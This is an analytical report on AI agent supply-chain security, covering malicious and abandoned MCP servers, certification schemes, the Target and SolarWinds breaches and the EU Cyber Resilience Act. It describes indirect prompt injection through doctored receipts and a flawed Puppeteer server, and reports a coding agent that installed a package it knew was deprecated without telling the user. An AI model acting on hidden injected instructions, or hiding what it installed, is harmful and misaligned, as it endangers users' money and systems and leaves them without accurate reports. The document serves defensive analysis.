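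Some attackers distribute malicious tools outside marketplaces. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes an operation that the security firm Apiiro calls MIOU. It offered MCP servers that posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. A user had to find one on GitHub, copy it and connect an agent to it. In Apiiro's test on a Windows computer, the server fetched its hidden program about 18 seconds after it started. One part of the malware watched for copied cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with one of the attackers' 23 addresses, so that a victim who pasted an address would pay the attackers.

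The malware started before the agent made its first tool call, so a request for approval before each call would have come too late. The attack also didn't rely on a planted instruction, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection in Gray Swan's competition would have left the user exposed.

The 23 addresses received about $49,900 at November prices. Apiiro published no number of victims, but it did study how users found the servers. One of the operation's projects came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might plausibly make. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects, 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches. A bot had written all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look active. A company in F's position might well check for stars and recent changes before connecting a tool like D, and these projects would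 have passed that check.

### A server that did not ask who was calling

Deployers also run badly protected tools of their own. In November 2026 Chainstack, which provides infrastructure for blockchain applications, disclosed that an attacker had read from a production database after entering through a test environment. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that the test environment contained an MCP server that required no login and had administrator rights over a whole cluster of machines. The attacker later used compromised machine identities (credentials that programs use with each other) to reach parts of the live system. A key for the company's private network then gave access to the database.

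The breach may have exposed some customers' names and email addresses. Chainstack itself, not an outside supplier, controlled the server, its rights and the credentials that connected testing to production. A test of a model would not have covered any of these. A fairly simple inspection of the environment could have found that the server required no login and had far too many rights, if the inspector knew the server existed. An inspector who looked only at the live system might have missed it.

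### Agents that install abandoned servers

The model plays a larger part when it chooses the tools. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports research by Glow Labs, part of the security company Glow. The researchers searched transcripts of real coding sessions for those in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one that its owners no longer maintain or recommend. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for it by name.

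Glow Labs looked only at sessions that contained a deprecated server, so the 98% figure describes where the bad names came from and doesn't measure how often agents choose badly. The researchers found the pattern in five products (Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Claude Cowork and Claude chat) and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

In one example, a developer wanted to connect to GitHub. GitHub maintains its own MCP server, but the agent picked an older one that Anthropic had published as a reference. That server's repository carries a notice that it will get no more security updates. Looking the package up first may not help. In another session, the agent checked the registry, read that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

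Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. Through an indirect prompt injection, an attacker can make the server start any program on the computer in place of the browser. The developer's earlier approval of the browser also lets this command run. When Glow Labs reported the flaw, the maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. They said they would consider marking the package as deprecated in the registry, which warns users but doesn't stop them installing it. Glow Labs had not seen attackers use the flaws.

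The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, roughly a million a month. Automated downloads probably inflate this figure, as they do for postmark-mcp. Even so, five of the packages were among the hundred most downloaded MCP packages on npm. Companies may have trouble finding the copies they run, because the agent fetches and starts the server in one step and the server never appears in the project's list of required packages.

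Several parties could help address this failure. The package owners could repair the flaws, and the firms that make the agent software could block deprecated servers or warn users about them. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, says blocking or warning works only if every such firm does it. Laboratories could update the information in their models, but Cohen thinks this unlikely because of the cost.

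An examiner could have found part of the problem by asking a coding agent a few hundred times to set up common connections and checking each package it chose against the registry. This would show the model's tendency to choose unmaintained packages, but not the flaw in Puppeteer. The result would also go out of date when the owners of another package stopped maintaining it, even if the model had not changed. If the agent installed the flawed server, the model's resistance to prompt injection would matter again, because the attacker needs the model to pass on the harmful request.

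### Who controlled the part that failed

These attacks were all noticed and made public, in many cases by a security company with a product to sell. They can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen, because undetected thefts are missing, and so are the many connections that work without trouble. The victims can't be added up either, because Mittwald counted projects, Google counted organisations and the reports on postmark-mcp counted downloads. The cases are better evidence of which parts can fail while the model works as intended.

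The table places each case with the party that had the most direct control over the failed part. Two placements are debatable. The Microsoft case might belong under the agent builder's suppliers rather than under PyPI, depending on how the attacker obtained the right to publish. The fake exchange tools appear under the deployer because the user chose and started them, although GitHub hosted them and recommended them in its search results.

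| Party in control | Case | What failed | Who else could have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | Mittwald, 2026 | An MCP server that exposed customers' session tokens | Customers, if they could grant narrower access |
| Tool provider | postmark-mcp, 2025 | A new release that copied all mail | Users who stayed on a release they had checked |
| Package registry | Microsoft Agent Framework, 2026 | Publishing rights, by an unexplained route | Microsoft, and builders who fixed an exact version |
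| Package registry | Cursor extension, 2026 | A marketplace listing for a malicious add-on | Developers, and firms that restrict add-ons |
| Agent builder | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Storage of tokens for hundreds of clients | Clients who accepted tokens only from approved addresses |
| Agent builder | Deprecated MCP servers, 2026 | The agent's choice of packages | Package owners and model laboratories |
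| Deployer | Chainstack, 2026 | A test server with no login and administrator rights | Nobody outside the company, in any obvious way |
| Deployer | Fake exchange tools, 2026 | The choice of an MCP server from GitHub | GitHub, by removing the projects |

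## Where do existing security certificates stop, and what has got past them?

Each existing security certification scheme has its own rule for what a certificate covers. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT products, covers one product and assumes, without checking, that its surroundings are secure. A SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes about a service provider, usually leaves out that provider's suppliers. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, applies to every system connected to card data. US federal agencies authorise a system in the setting where they use it, and a named official accepts the remaining risk.

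Attackers have got past some of these certificates. In 2013 they stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target within three months of its PCI certification. In 2020 they hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds product with a Common Criteria certificate.

### Common Criteria

Under Common Criteria, the maker first sets the boundary of what will be examined, called the target of evaluation. *CC:2022* (2022), the scheme's general rules, allows this to be a whole product, part of one, or several together, as long as nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. The maker also writes a "security target", which names the threats the product should resist and the assumptions it makes about its surroundings. A laboratory tests the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate.

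The examiners do not evaluate anything outside the boundary, and they accept the maker's assumptions without testing them. A maker may assume, for example, that administrators keep the product in a locked room, that users never write down their passwords, or that nobody connects the product to an untrusted network. One reason for this rule is that checking every surrounding control could make an evaluation unaffordable.

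Builder B could put its own software and one release of the receipt reader D inside the boundary. Laboratory A's model runs on A's computers, so B would probably have to leave it outside and write an assumption about it. If B assumed that the model never obeys instructions hidden in a receipt, the evaluation would treat the agent's main weakness as already solved. The examiners could reject that assumption, because they are also meant to catch unrealistic ones. B would do better to treat the model as untrusted and put a reference monitor inside the boundary. Employer F could then learn from the certificate that the monitor checks every payment, whatever the model requests.

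A certificate of this kind also specifies the product's settings, because some options can stop a product from meeting the requirements. F would have to install the agent exactly as the certified instructions describe, and no examiner would visit F to check.

### SOC 2

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a service provider's controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report covers the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers how they worked over a period, often six months or more. Companies often advertise the result as a certificate, but strictly it is an auditor's report.

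SOC 2 suits B better if B hosts the agent as an online service. Auditors would then call A a subservice organisation, a supplier that runs part of B's service. B can report on A in two ways. The accounting firm Schneider Downs' guide *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains the carve-out method, in which B describes what A does and which controls it expects A to have, but the auditor doesn't examine A. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests both companies and gives an opinion on both, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*.

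Lorraine writes in *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide for people preparing these reports, that companies seldom use the inclusive method. This is probably because A would have to open its systems to B's auditor and to the auditors of all its other customers. It is easier for A to commission one report about itself and send everyone a copy. F could collect separate reports on A and B, but the reports might cover different months, and neither auditor would have examined how the two systems work together.

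Both methods also require a list of controls that the customer must run. For the expense agent, F might have to keep the payroll list up to date, remove access for people who leave, and set a sensible payment limit. The report on B is still accurate if F does none of this. Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, points out that such a report helps a customer assess its risk but doesn't relieve the customer of responsibility for it.

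The AICPA also has a broader examination, of a company's cybersecurity risk management. According to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022), the company's managers are responsible for all the controls in its programme, including those that third parties run, and must describe them all. F could commission this examination of itself, and its managers would then have to describe the controls that A, mail company C and payment company E run for F. F still couldn't make E let an auditor in.

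### PCI DSS

Card companies require merchants that take card payments to follow PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) defines a "cardholder data environment" that includes the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data. It also includes systems that don't handle card data but have unrestricted connections to systems that do. The Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Highlights* adds anything else that could affect the security of this environment.

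Companies can reduce the scope by segmenting their networks so that other machines can't reach the card systems. They must review the scope at least every twelve months and after any significant change, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The accounting firm Crowe says in its guide *PCI DSS v4.0.1* that this review must also identify third-party connections to the card environment.

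The expense agent pays into bank accounts, so the standard might not apply to it. But if F also let the agent book train tickets with a company card and put the card number in its instructions, B's software would send the number to A with every request, which would bring A's computers into scope. D would be in scope too, because it runs on the same machine and could read the agent's files. F could avoid most of this by letting E store the card number and giving the agent a substitute code that works only at E. Reducing the scope would also improve security here, because A and D would no longer have the card number.

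PCI DSS protects card data and has little to do with whether a payment is correct. A doctored receipt that sends €84 to a stranger's bank account exposes no card number, so an assessor could find no violation.

### US federal authorisation

Federal agencies follow NIST's Risk Management Framework. An agency draws a boundary around a system, chooses controls for it, and has assessors test those controls as installed. A senior manager, the authorizing official, reads the results and decides whether the agency may operate the system. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The official can attach conditions or withdraw the approval later.

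The boundary excludes connected systems that have their own authorisation. For cloud services, agencies can reuse a security review from the FedRAMP programme instead of each examining the same provider from the beginning.

If F were a federal agency, its assessors would examine B's software and D on F's own servers, with F's real payroll list and €200 limit. A, C and E would need separate authorisations. F's official would have to weigh the risk of connecting to them, but couldn't inspect their systems in the same detail or stop them from changing. Having to sign would still give that official a reason to ask hard questions before the agent goes live.

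### Who would be examined

The table applies each rule to the expense agent. SOC 2, PCI DSS and federal authorisation don't fit the original example exactly, so the headings state the change each one needs.

| Party | Common Criteria, for B's product | SOC 2 on B, if B hosts the agent | PCI DSS, if the agent holds a card number | US authorisation, if F is an agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, laboratory | No, B makes assumptions about it | Usually carved out | Yes, if prompts contain the number | Separately |
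| B, agent builder | Yes, one version with fixed settings | Yes | Its software, as installed at F | Its software, as installed at F |
| C, mail company | No | Probably not, as it is F's supplier | Only if card numbers pass through the mailbox | Separately |
| D, volunteers | Only the release that B puts inside the boundary | At most through B's checks on the software it uses | The program, unless F isolates it | The program, as part of F's system |
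| E, payment company | No | Probably not, as it is F's supplier | Yes, usually in its own assessment | Separately |
| F, deployer | No, but it must follow the instructions | No, but it must run the listed controls | Yes | Yes |

Only the federal rule would clearly have the same assessors examine D, B's software and F's settings with the agent's whole job in mind. They could mail in a doctored receipt and see where the money went. A PCI assessor might examine the same machine, but mainly to check whether card data could leak. No column covers D's volunteers themselves.

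### Target, 2013

Target's assessor, the security company Trustwave, certified it as compliant with PCI DSS on 20 September 2013, according to *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* (Mulligan, 2014), the written answers of Target's chief financial officer to a Senate committee. In *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, Mulligan testified that Target had met about 300 requirements, and that intruders seemed to have entered its network on 12 November, 53 days after the certification.

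The attackers got into Target's network with a password stolen from Fazio Mechanical, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on published accounts, says Fazio had remote access to the network for billing, contracts and project management. The attackers had emailed malware to Fazio at least two months before the breach, possibly while Trustwave was still finishing its work. They later put malware on Target's tills that copied card details from the tills' memory before Target encrypted the details.

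Target could have stopped the attack after it began. Its monitoring software raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed a program for moving the stolen data out, but the security team didn't act on them. The first data left two days later. The Justice Department told Target about suspicious card activity on 12 December. The attackers took details of about 40 million cards, and names, addresses and other personal data of up to 70 million people.

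The certificate covered the part of Target's network that handles card payments. Fazio's password opened a billing system, and the PCI Security Standards Council's rule covered that system too if an intruder could get from it to the tills. The council had written in its *Frequently Asked Question* (2012), published the year before, that all connected systems should be considered in scope for a review, and that other systems on the network could come into scope if they weren't adequately isolated.

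Days after the breach, Target hired consultants from Verizon to attack its network from the inside. According to their confidential report, which the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained, they found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the tills. They once reached the checkout lanes after breaking into a deli meat scale in a different store. They also found default passwords on important servers and cracked 86% of 547,470 passwords within a week. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the report was authentic.

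Trustwave may have accepted a separation between networks that didn't really exist, or the separation may have been real and Target undid it in the seven weeks before the attack. The first explanation seems more likely to me given Verizon's findings, because a company doesn't usually end up with default passwords and an open network of that size in a few weeks.

The case is inconclusive because Verizon tested the whole network, including systems an assessor might properly have left out, and it is still unclear how the attackers got from the billing system to the tills.

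Target later settled with the attorneys general of most US states for $18.5 million. Their *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* required Target to separate its card systems from the rest of its network, map the connections between them, and write procedures for auditing its vendors. The first two requirements expired after five years. Well before the settlement, the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* put Target's reported costs at $248 million.

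### SolarWinds, 2020

Companies and governments use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor their networks. Spain's national certification body certified one version, Orion Suite for Federal Government v3.0, at EAL2, the second-lowest of Common Criteria's seven levels, with an added check on how SolarWinds handles reported flaws. According to the *Certification Report* (CCN, 2019), the evaluation excluded the operating systems, web servers and database software, and assumed attackers had only basic ability. The certificate does not guarantee resistance to threats missing from the security target.

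According to *Orion Suite for Federal Government v3.0*, a notice from the reseller DLT, the same version was also on the US Defense Department's approved products list. SolarWinds had a SOC 2 Type II report too, but the company's announcement shows that the report covered a different product, Database Performance Monitor. A buyer who read only the headline, "SolarWinds Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification", could easily have missed this.

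The attackers put malicious code into Orion without changing its source code. They compromised the build system, which turns source code into the finished program, according to company filings reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). As with the malicious Microsoft Agent Framework releases, someone who read the stored code would have found it clean. Customers received the malicious code, known as SUNBURST, in updates that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. The updates looked genuine because SolarWinds had digitally signed them.

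According to SolarWinds' *FAQ* (2021), the three versions that contained SUNBURST were 2019.4 hotfix 5, 2020.2, and 2020.2 hotfix 1. The certified suite used a platform version from 2017, which SolarWinds lists as unaffected. Its evaluation ended in July 2018, about twenty months before the first malicious update.

A customer who followed the certified instructions would probably have avoided SUNBURST. One of the 32 required settings switched off Orion's check for updates, because an update might install a version that nobody had evaluated. But the same customer would have missed security fixes. SolarWinds lists every older version as vulnerable to SUPERNOVA, separate malware that attackers could install through a flaw in Orion. The certified settings disabled one of Orion's interfaces, so that customer may have been less exposed, but SolarWinds advised upgrading to a version the certificate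 didn't cover.

The examiners checked how SolarWinds tracked versions, delivered the product and handled flaws, but none of the checks in the report covers the security of the build system. The Common Criteria requirement for development security begins at EAL3. A strict inspection in 2018 might have led SolarWinds to protect its build system better, but it could not have found the intruders, whose first known change to Orion dates from October 2019.

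After the breach, Orion received another Common Criteria certificate, valid from August 2021 to August 2026, at the same EAL2 level with the same added check (sec-certs, *SolarWinds Orion Suite for Federal Government V4.1*). Attackers had corrupted Orion's build system, but this level doesn't require examiners to look at development security.

Federal authorisation didn't prevent the damage either. US government agencies were supposed to authorise the systems they ran, but some were among the victims. On 13 December 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an emergency directive about Orion.

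### Did certification fail?

SolarWinds' certificate was accurate about what it covered. The certified version didn't contain SUNBURST, and the report named the exact version and settings and warned about threats outside its list. Customers who installed later versions were no longer using the product that the examiners had tested, but they had good reasons to update, because software that never changes soon becomes unsafe. A certificate that stops applying at the next update can be correct and still give most users little protection.

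This defence is much weaker for Target. PCI DSS already covered connected systems, and Verizon's findings suggest that Target's were largely unprotected. If those findings are right, the scope rule was broad enough, but the examination or Target's upkeep after it was inadequate.

Target said in a filing quoted by the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, that its assessor had found it compliant but that it expected the card networks' investigator to claim otherwise. Digital Transactions, a payments trade magazine, described a growing list of retailers and payment processors that had reported a breach within a year of passing their annual inspection. If investigators always conclude that a breached company was non-compliant, no breach can count as evidence against the standard.

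Companies often fall out of compliance between assessments. In Verizon's Payment Security Reports, the share of organisations that met every PCI requirement at an interim check was 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. The reports cover organisations that Verizon and its partners assessed, which may not represent all merchants. The measure is also strict, because a single missed requirement counts as a failure. A company with an independent 99.5% chance of meeting each of 300 requirements would meet all of them only about 22% of the time. Low figures therefore show that many certified companies soon miss at least one requirement, but not how easily an attacker could get in.

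It is hard to make a good comparison of how often certified companies and similar uncertified ones are breached. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access and protection against malware, which plausibly prevent many ordinary attacks. But companies that seek certification may already be more careful than those that don't, and breaches that are unnoticed or uninsured don't lead to claims. The figure also concerns a company's own controls, so it gives F little idea of how often attackers get in through a supplier, as happened to Target and to SolarWinds' customers.

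## What does the EU Cyber Resilience Act make a manufacturer answer for?

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation that sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or a network. Compliance is mandatory, whereas Common Criteria certificates and SOC 2 reports are voluntary. The Act applies to products that a manufacturer supplies in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. The manufacturer answers to national authorities for the whole product, which can include software on remote servers.

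Builder B is the manufacturer of the expense agent. If employer F installs the agent on its own servers, B answers for its software and must check the parts that others made, such as laboratory A's model and receipt reader D. If F's staff only use the agent through a browser, the Act generally doesn't apply, although B then holds more of F's data and credentials.

The Act has been in force since December 2024, but its main duties start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced a long guidance document, C(2026) 5252, on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow it. The Commission had opened a consultation on a draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation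 (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), in March.

### The main duties

An annex to the Act lists "essential requirements" in two parts. The first covers the product, which must be secure enough for the risks it faces, go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and have secure default settings and a small attack surface. The second covers what the manufacturer does afterwards, such as testing the product regularly, fixing flaws and keeping a software bill of materials. The requirements describe results and leave the methods to the manufacturer, who must justify its choices in a written risk assessment and keep it up to date.

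The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Five years is a minimum, not a standard term, according to law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Data and Cyber Update* (2026), so a product that people keep for ten years needs longer support. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. D's volunteers can stop work on the receipt reader at any time, but B would still have to deal with D's flaws until the support period ends.

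Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. A manufacturer that breaches the essential requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* by the Italian software company noze.

### Who checks the product

Manufacturers of most products can do the conformity assessment themselves. The Act has stricter procedures for "important" products, such as password managers and firewalls, and for a short list of "critical" ones. According to an independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, a product's core functionality decides its category. An operating system is an important product, but containing one doesn't put a smartphone in that category.

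The expense agent's core function is processing expense claims, which is on neither list, so B could very probably assess the agent without an outside body. The CE mark on B's agent would then be a supplier's declaration in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, not a certificate. F couldn't easily tell this from the mark, because a firewall that an outside body has examined carries the same mark.

B would also have little to measure its agent against. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers, but only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The EU had not cited any standard for the Act by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

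The first supporting standard came out on 18 November. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of general principles, from design to the end of support, and reports that over 30 more standards are in preparation. The announcement doesn't mention citation, so the presumption may not apply yet. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI, one of Europe's three standards bodies, had started the approval process for 17 standards in August. The detailed standards cover product types such as browsers, operating systems and routers. B would have to work from the general principles and its own risk assessment.

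### Reporting since September 2026

One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report any actively exploited vulnerability in their product and any severe incident that affects its security, even if they sold the product years ago and no longer support it.

Suppose the malicious release of Microsoft Agent Framework on 17 November had reached customers through B's installer. The Act treats the introduction of malicious code into a product as a severe incident. If B became reasonably certain of this at 3 p.m. on 18 November, it would have to send the authorities an early warning by 3 p.m. the next day and a fuller notification by 3 p.m. on 21 November. The final report would be due within a month of that notification. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is instead due 14 days after a fix becomes available. B would send each report once, through a platform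 that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened in September. It would also have to tell the affected users.

The deadlines start when B, after a first assessment, is reasonably certain that something reportable has happened. The platform doesn't record that moment, so B would have to prove it from its own records, as cyberresilienceact.eu points out. A larger problem is that B may never find out about the event, because F has the agent's logs and the Act doesn't oblige users to share theirs with the manufacturer.

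According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If B had included the abandoned Puppeteer server, for example, B wouldn't have to report the serious flaw that Glow Labs found there until someone used it against B's agent, but B would still have to deal with the flaw.

It's less clear what B should do about a doctored receipt that F's agent has paid. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover a model that follows hidden instructions. On that reading, B would have to report within 24 hours of learning that attackers were redirecting payments this way. Manufacturers of agents might then report often, because attackers in Gray Swan's competition succeeded against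 every model.

### Which remote software belongs to the product

The Act counts some remote software as part of the product and calls it a "remote data processing solution". Under the guidance, the processing must first take place at a distance, typically outside the user's own environment. Two further questions determine whether the software counts.

**Does the product need the processing for one of its functions?** It can be any function, not only the main one. The European Commission's draft gives synchronising files, setting up a new user and receiving updates as examples. If people can switch a lamp on by hand or through an app, the software behind the app still meets this test, because remote switching is one of the lamp's functions. Software that only gathers usage statistics doesn't.

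**Did the manufacturer make the software, or have it made?** According to the draft, software from an outside firm qualifies if the firm builds it solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, and the manufacturer owns the result. A standard service used under licence doesn't qualify, even if it is slightly modified. The manufacturer's own program can qualify no matter who runs the servers, including a cloud provider, but the server hardware never does.

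| Needed for a function? | Made by or for the manufacturer? | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Treat the software as part of the product and make it meet the essential requirements |
| Yes | No | Treat it as a third-party component, with due diligence and protective measures in the product |
| No | Either | Consider its risks in the risk assessment |

Due diligence means checking the security of a third-party component both before and while relying on it. The draft lets manufacturers use existing evidence for this, including ISO/IEC 27001 certificates (a standard for managing information security) and proof that a supplier complies with other EU security laws. It also suggests writing security guarantees into supplier contracts.

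According to law firm summaries, the final guidance keeps these conditions. Stephenson Harwood stresses that a remote service must meet all of them to count as part of the product.

The test covers only part of a manufacturer's organisation. It excludes human resources software, customer databases and build systems, as law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. If attackers corrupted a build system, as they did at SolarWinds, the manufacturer would still answer for the malicious code, because customers would receive it inside the product. But the authorities wouldn't assess the build system as part of the product beforehand.

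Update servers are harder to classify. Orrick lists infrastructure that distributes security updates as an excluded internal system. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, counts a manufacturer's own update service as part of the product. The draft named receiving updates as a product function but excluded the distribution of updates to "edge locations" (servers near the users), so an update system may be partly inside the product and partly outside it.

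### The banking app

One of the five worked cases in the European Commission's draft guidance is a fictional banking app. When a customer makes a transfer on their phone, the app sends the request to an interface that the bank wrote and runs on its own servers. The app can't make transfers without this interface, so the interface is part of the product.

The app also notifies customers when money moves. The bank wrote the notification program, which is part of the product, but runs it on a cloud company's platform, which is a third-party component. The support chat is also a third-party component because another company wrote it and runs it. The bank should check that company and keep the chat separate from the banking functions, since an attacker could use the chat to impersonate the bank.

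The bank's account system and the ledger where it records the transfer are behind the interface. The draft places both outside the product because they don't interact directly with the app. This is hard to reconcile with the first question, since a transfer can't go through without a ledger. The Commission seems to have added a practical limit, without which the Act could extend from one connected system to the next until it covered every system a bank owns.

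An attacker who controls the ledger could still change the result that the customer sees, so the Act requires the bank to consider this risk and protect the app against it, for example by verifying the responses the app receives. The Act does not require the bank to secure the ledger itself, although the bank owns it and could do so directly, because other EU law covers the ledger's security.

### The expense agent, installed and in a browser

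In the original example, F installs B's software on its own servers. That makes the software a product under the Act, and B can apply the two questions to everything the software relies on.

| Part | Needed? | Made by or for B? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's server for activating the agent, if it has one | Yes | Yes | Part of the product |
| A's model | Yes | No | Third-party component |
| Receipt reader D | Yes | No | Third-party component, though it runs at F and not remotely |
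| Mail company C and payment company E | Yes | No | Third-party components if B built them in, less clear if F chose them |
| F's payroll list and €200 limit | Yes | No, they are F's settings | Conditions of use that B must consider in its risk assessment |

The draft treats an online storage service that an e-reader company has chosen for its customers' books as a component, so the company owes due diligence on it. Under the draft, a smartphone maker owes no such diligence on the phone network, because the phone only has to connect correctly to whichever network there is. If B's agent works only with E, E resembles the storage service. If the agent works with any mailbox, B could argue that C is more like the phone network, though C stores and processes the messages.

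The answer for A depends on who owns the model. If A trained a model solely to B's specifications and B owned it, the model would become part of the product. If B only adjusted A's standard model with examples of receipts, the model would probably still count as a slightly modified standard service, and so as a component.

B must do due diligence on the model because it is a component. A certificate for A's servers would help, but B would learn little from it about how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a receipt. B could use results like those from Gray Swan's competition to estimate that. A generally has no duties under the Act for a model that customers reach only over the internet, so B is the only party in this chain that is responsible under the Act for how the model behaves inside the agent.

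The second version of the agent runs on B's servers, and F's staff open it in a browser. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the final guidance excludes software that runs remotely and that users only access, unless it supports a function of another product. Downloaded programs and browser extensions are in scope, but ordinary websites and web applications are not. B could therefore leave the Act's scope by changing how it delivers the same agent.

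That agent would arguably be the more dangerous of the two, because B would hold all its customers' tokens, as Salesloft did for Drift. The Mittwald break-in also happened at a service that customers reached remotely. Cloud providers have duties under NIS2, an EU directive on how organisations manage cybersecurity risk. But those duties concern the provider's organisation and don't include a CE mark or a five-year support period for the agent.

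Adding a phone app can bring the hosted agent back into scope. Suppose B also offers an app for photographing receipts. The app is a product, it can't process a claim without B's servers, and B wrote the software on those servers. By the two questions, the software that handles the app's claims becomes part of the product, though the parts of B's service that the app never uses could stay outside. Two customers with nearly the same agent might have different legal protection because only one of them uses the app.

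### Risks that B cannot pass to F

The Act requires a manufacturer to design a product that can withstand the agent's connected environment, but not to govern that environment. The European Commission's draft takes this approach throughout, placing protective measures "on the product itself" for risks that arise elsewhere.

B also can't avoid this duty with a warning in the manual. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a control system whose manual restricts it to trusted networks. That note doesn't replace a login on the control interface. A manufacturer may plan for a protected environment, but the protection must be real, documented and part of the product's intended purpose.

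Unlike Common Criteria, which doesn't require a manufacturer's realistic assumptions to be verified, the Act requires the manufacturer to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including in ways it didn't intend. According to Orrick, the manufacturer's budget, commercial strategy and tolerance for risk don't determine how much security is enough. If the available measures can't reduce a risk sufficiently, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

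B could not rely on instructing F to keep doctored receipts out of the mailbox, because the agent's purpose is to read receipts that other people send. B would have to build in protection, such as a reference monitor that allows payments only into accounts on the payroll list. B should probably also expect some customers to set the payment limit too high. If B found no adequate protection, it could remove automatic payment and have a manager approve every claim, though fewer customers might then buy the agent.

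Read strictly, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would stop manufacturers from selling any agent that reads strangers' mail. Under the draft, a vulnerability is known if it appears in a public database or if reliable media have reported it prominently, and models' weakness to hidden instructions is public knowledge. But the requirement depends on the risk assessment, and a vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it under practical conditions. B could argue that the model's weakness isn't exploitable for theft if the monitor refuses every payment to an outsider. That argument wouldn't cover a receipt that inflates a claim by someone on the payroll, because the payment wouldn't go to an outsider.

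Some attacks, such as the theft of F's token from C, happen outside the product. B can design the agent to request only a token with narrow permissions, but it can't protect C's server. The Act doesn't require C to protect the server either, unless C also supplies a product that depends on it.

### When an update makes a new product

A change after the sale is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the intended purpose. The Act then treats the changed product as new, and the affected parts need a new conformity assessment. The size of the change doesn't matter. SCHUTZWERK points out that even adding a persistent login can qualify if it creates new tokens that an attacker could steal.

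Security updates usually don't count as substantial modifications, because they reduce risk. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission added a warning to the final text that even a security update can be substantial if it creates risks the original assessment didn't foresee, for instance by changing where data flows or opening a new external interface. B wouldn't normally need a new assessment if it fixed a flaw in D, but it probably would if it gave the agent a new tool for signing contracts.

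The rule is looser for changes that suppliers make. Under the European Commission's draft, a major change by a third-party cloud provider isn't a substantial modification, because the manufacturer isn't responsible for the provider's software. If the same rule applies to A, A could replace the model behind its API and B's CE mark would stay valid without a new conformity assessment. That would spare B from repeating the whole procedure each time A improves its model, but B's customers could be using an agent whose most unpredictable part has changed since it was last assessed. The draft encourages manufacturers to ask their providers to tell them about such changes, and B might then have to revise its risk assessment or add protection.

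SCHUTZWERK notes that the main duties apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if they are substantially modified after that date. A version of a software product counts as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers it, even if a customer downloads it much later. If B offered the agent in 2026 and made only minor updates afterwards, B would seem to owe only the reporting duties for a copy sold in 2028. But it would be difficult to keep a useful agent almost unchanged for that long.

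### Volunteers and open-source stewards

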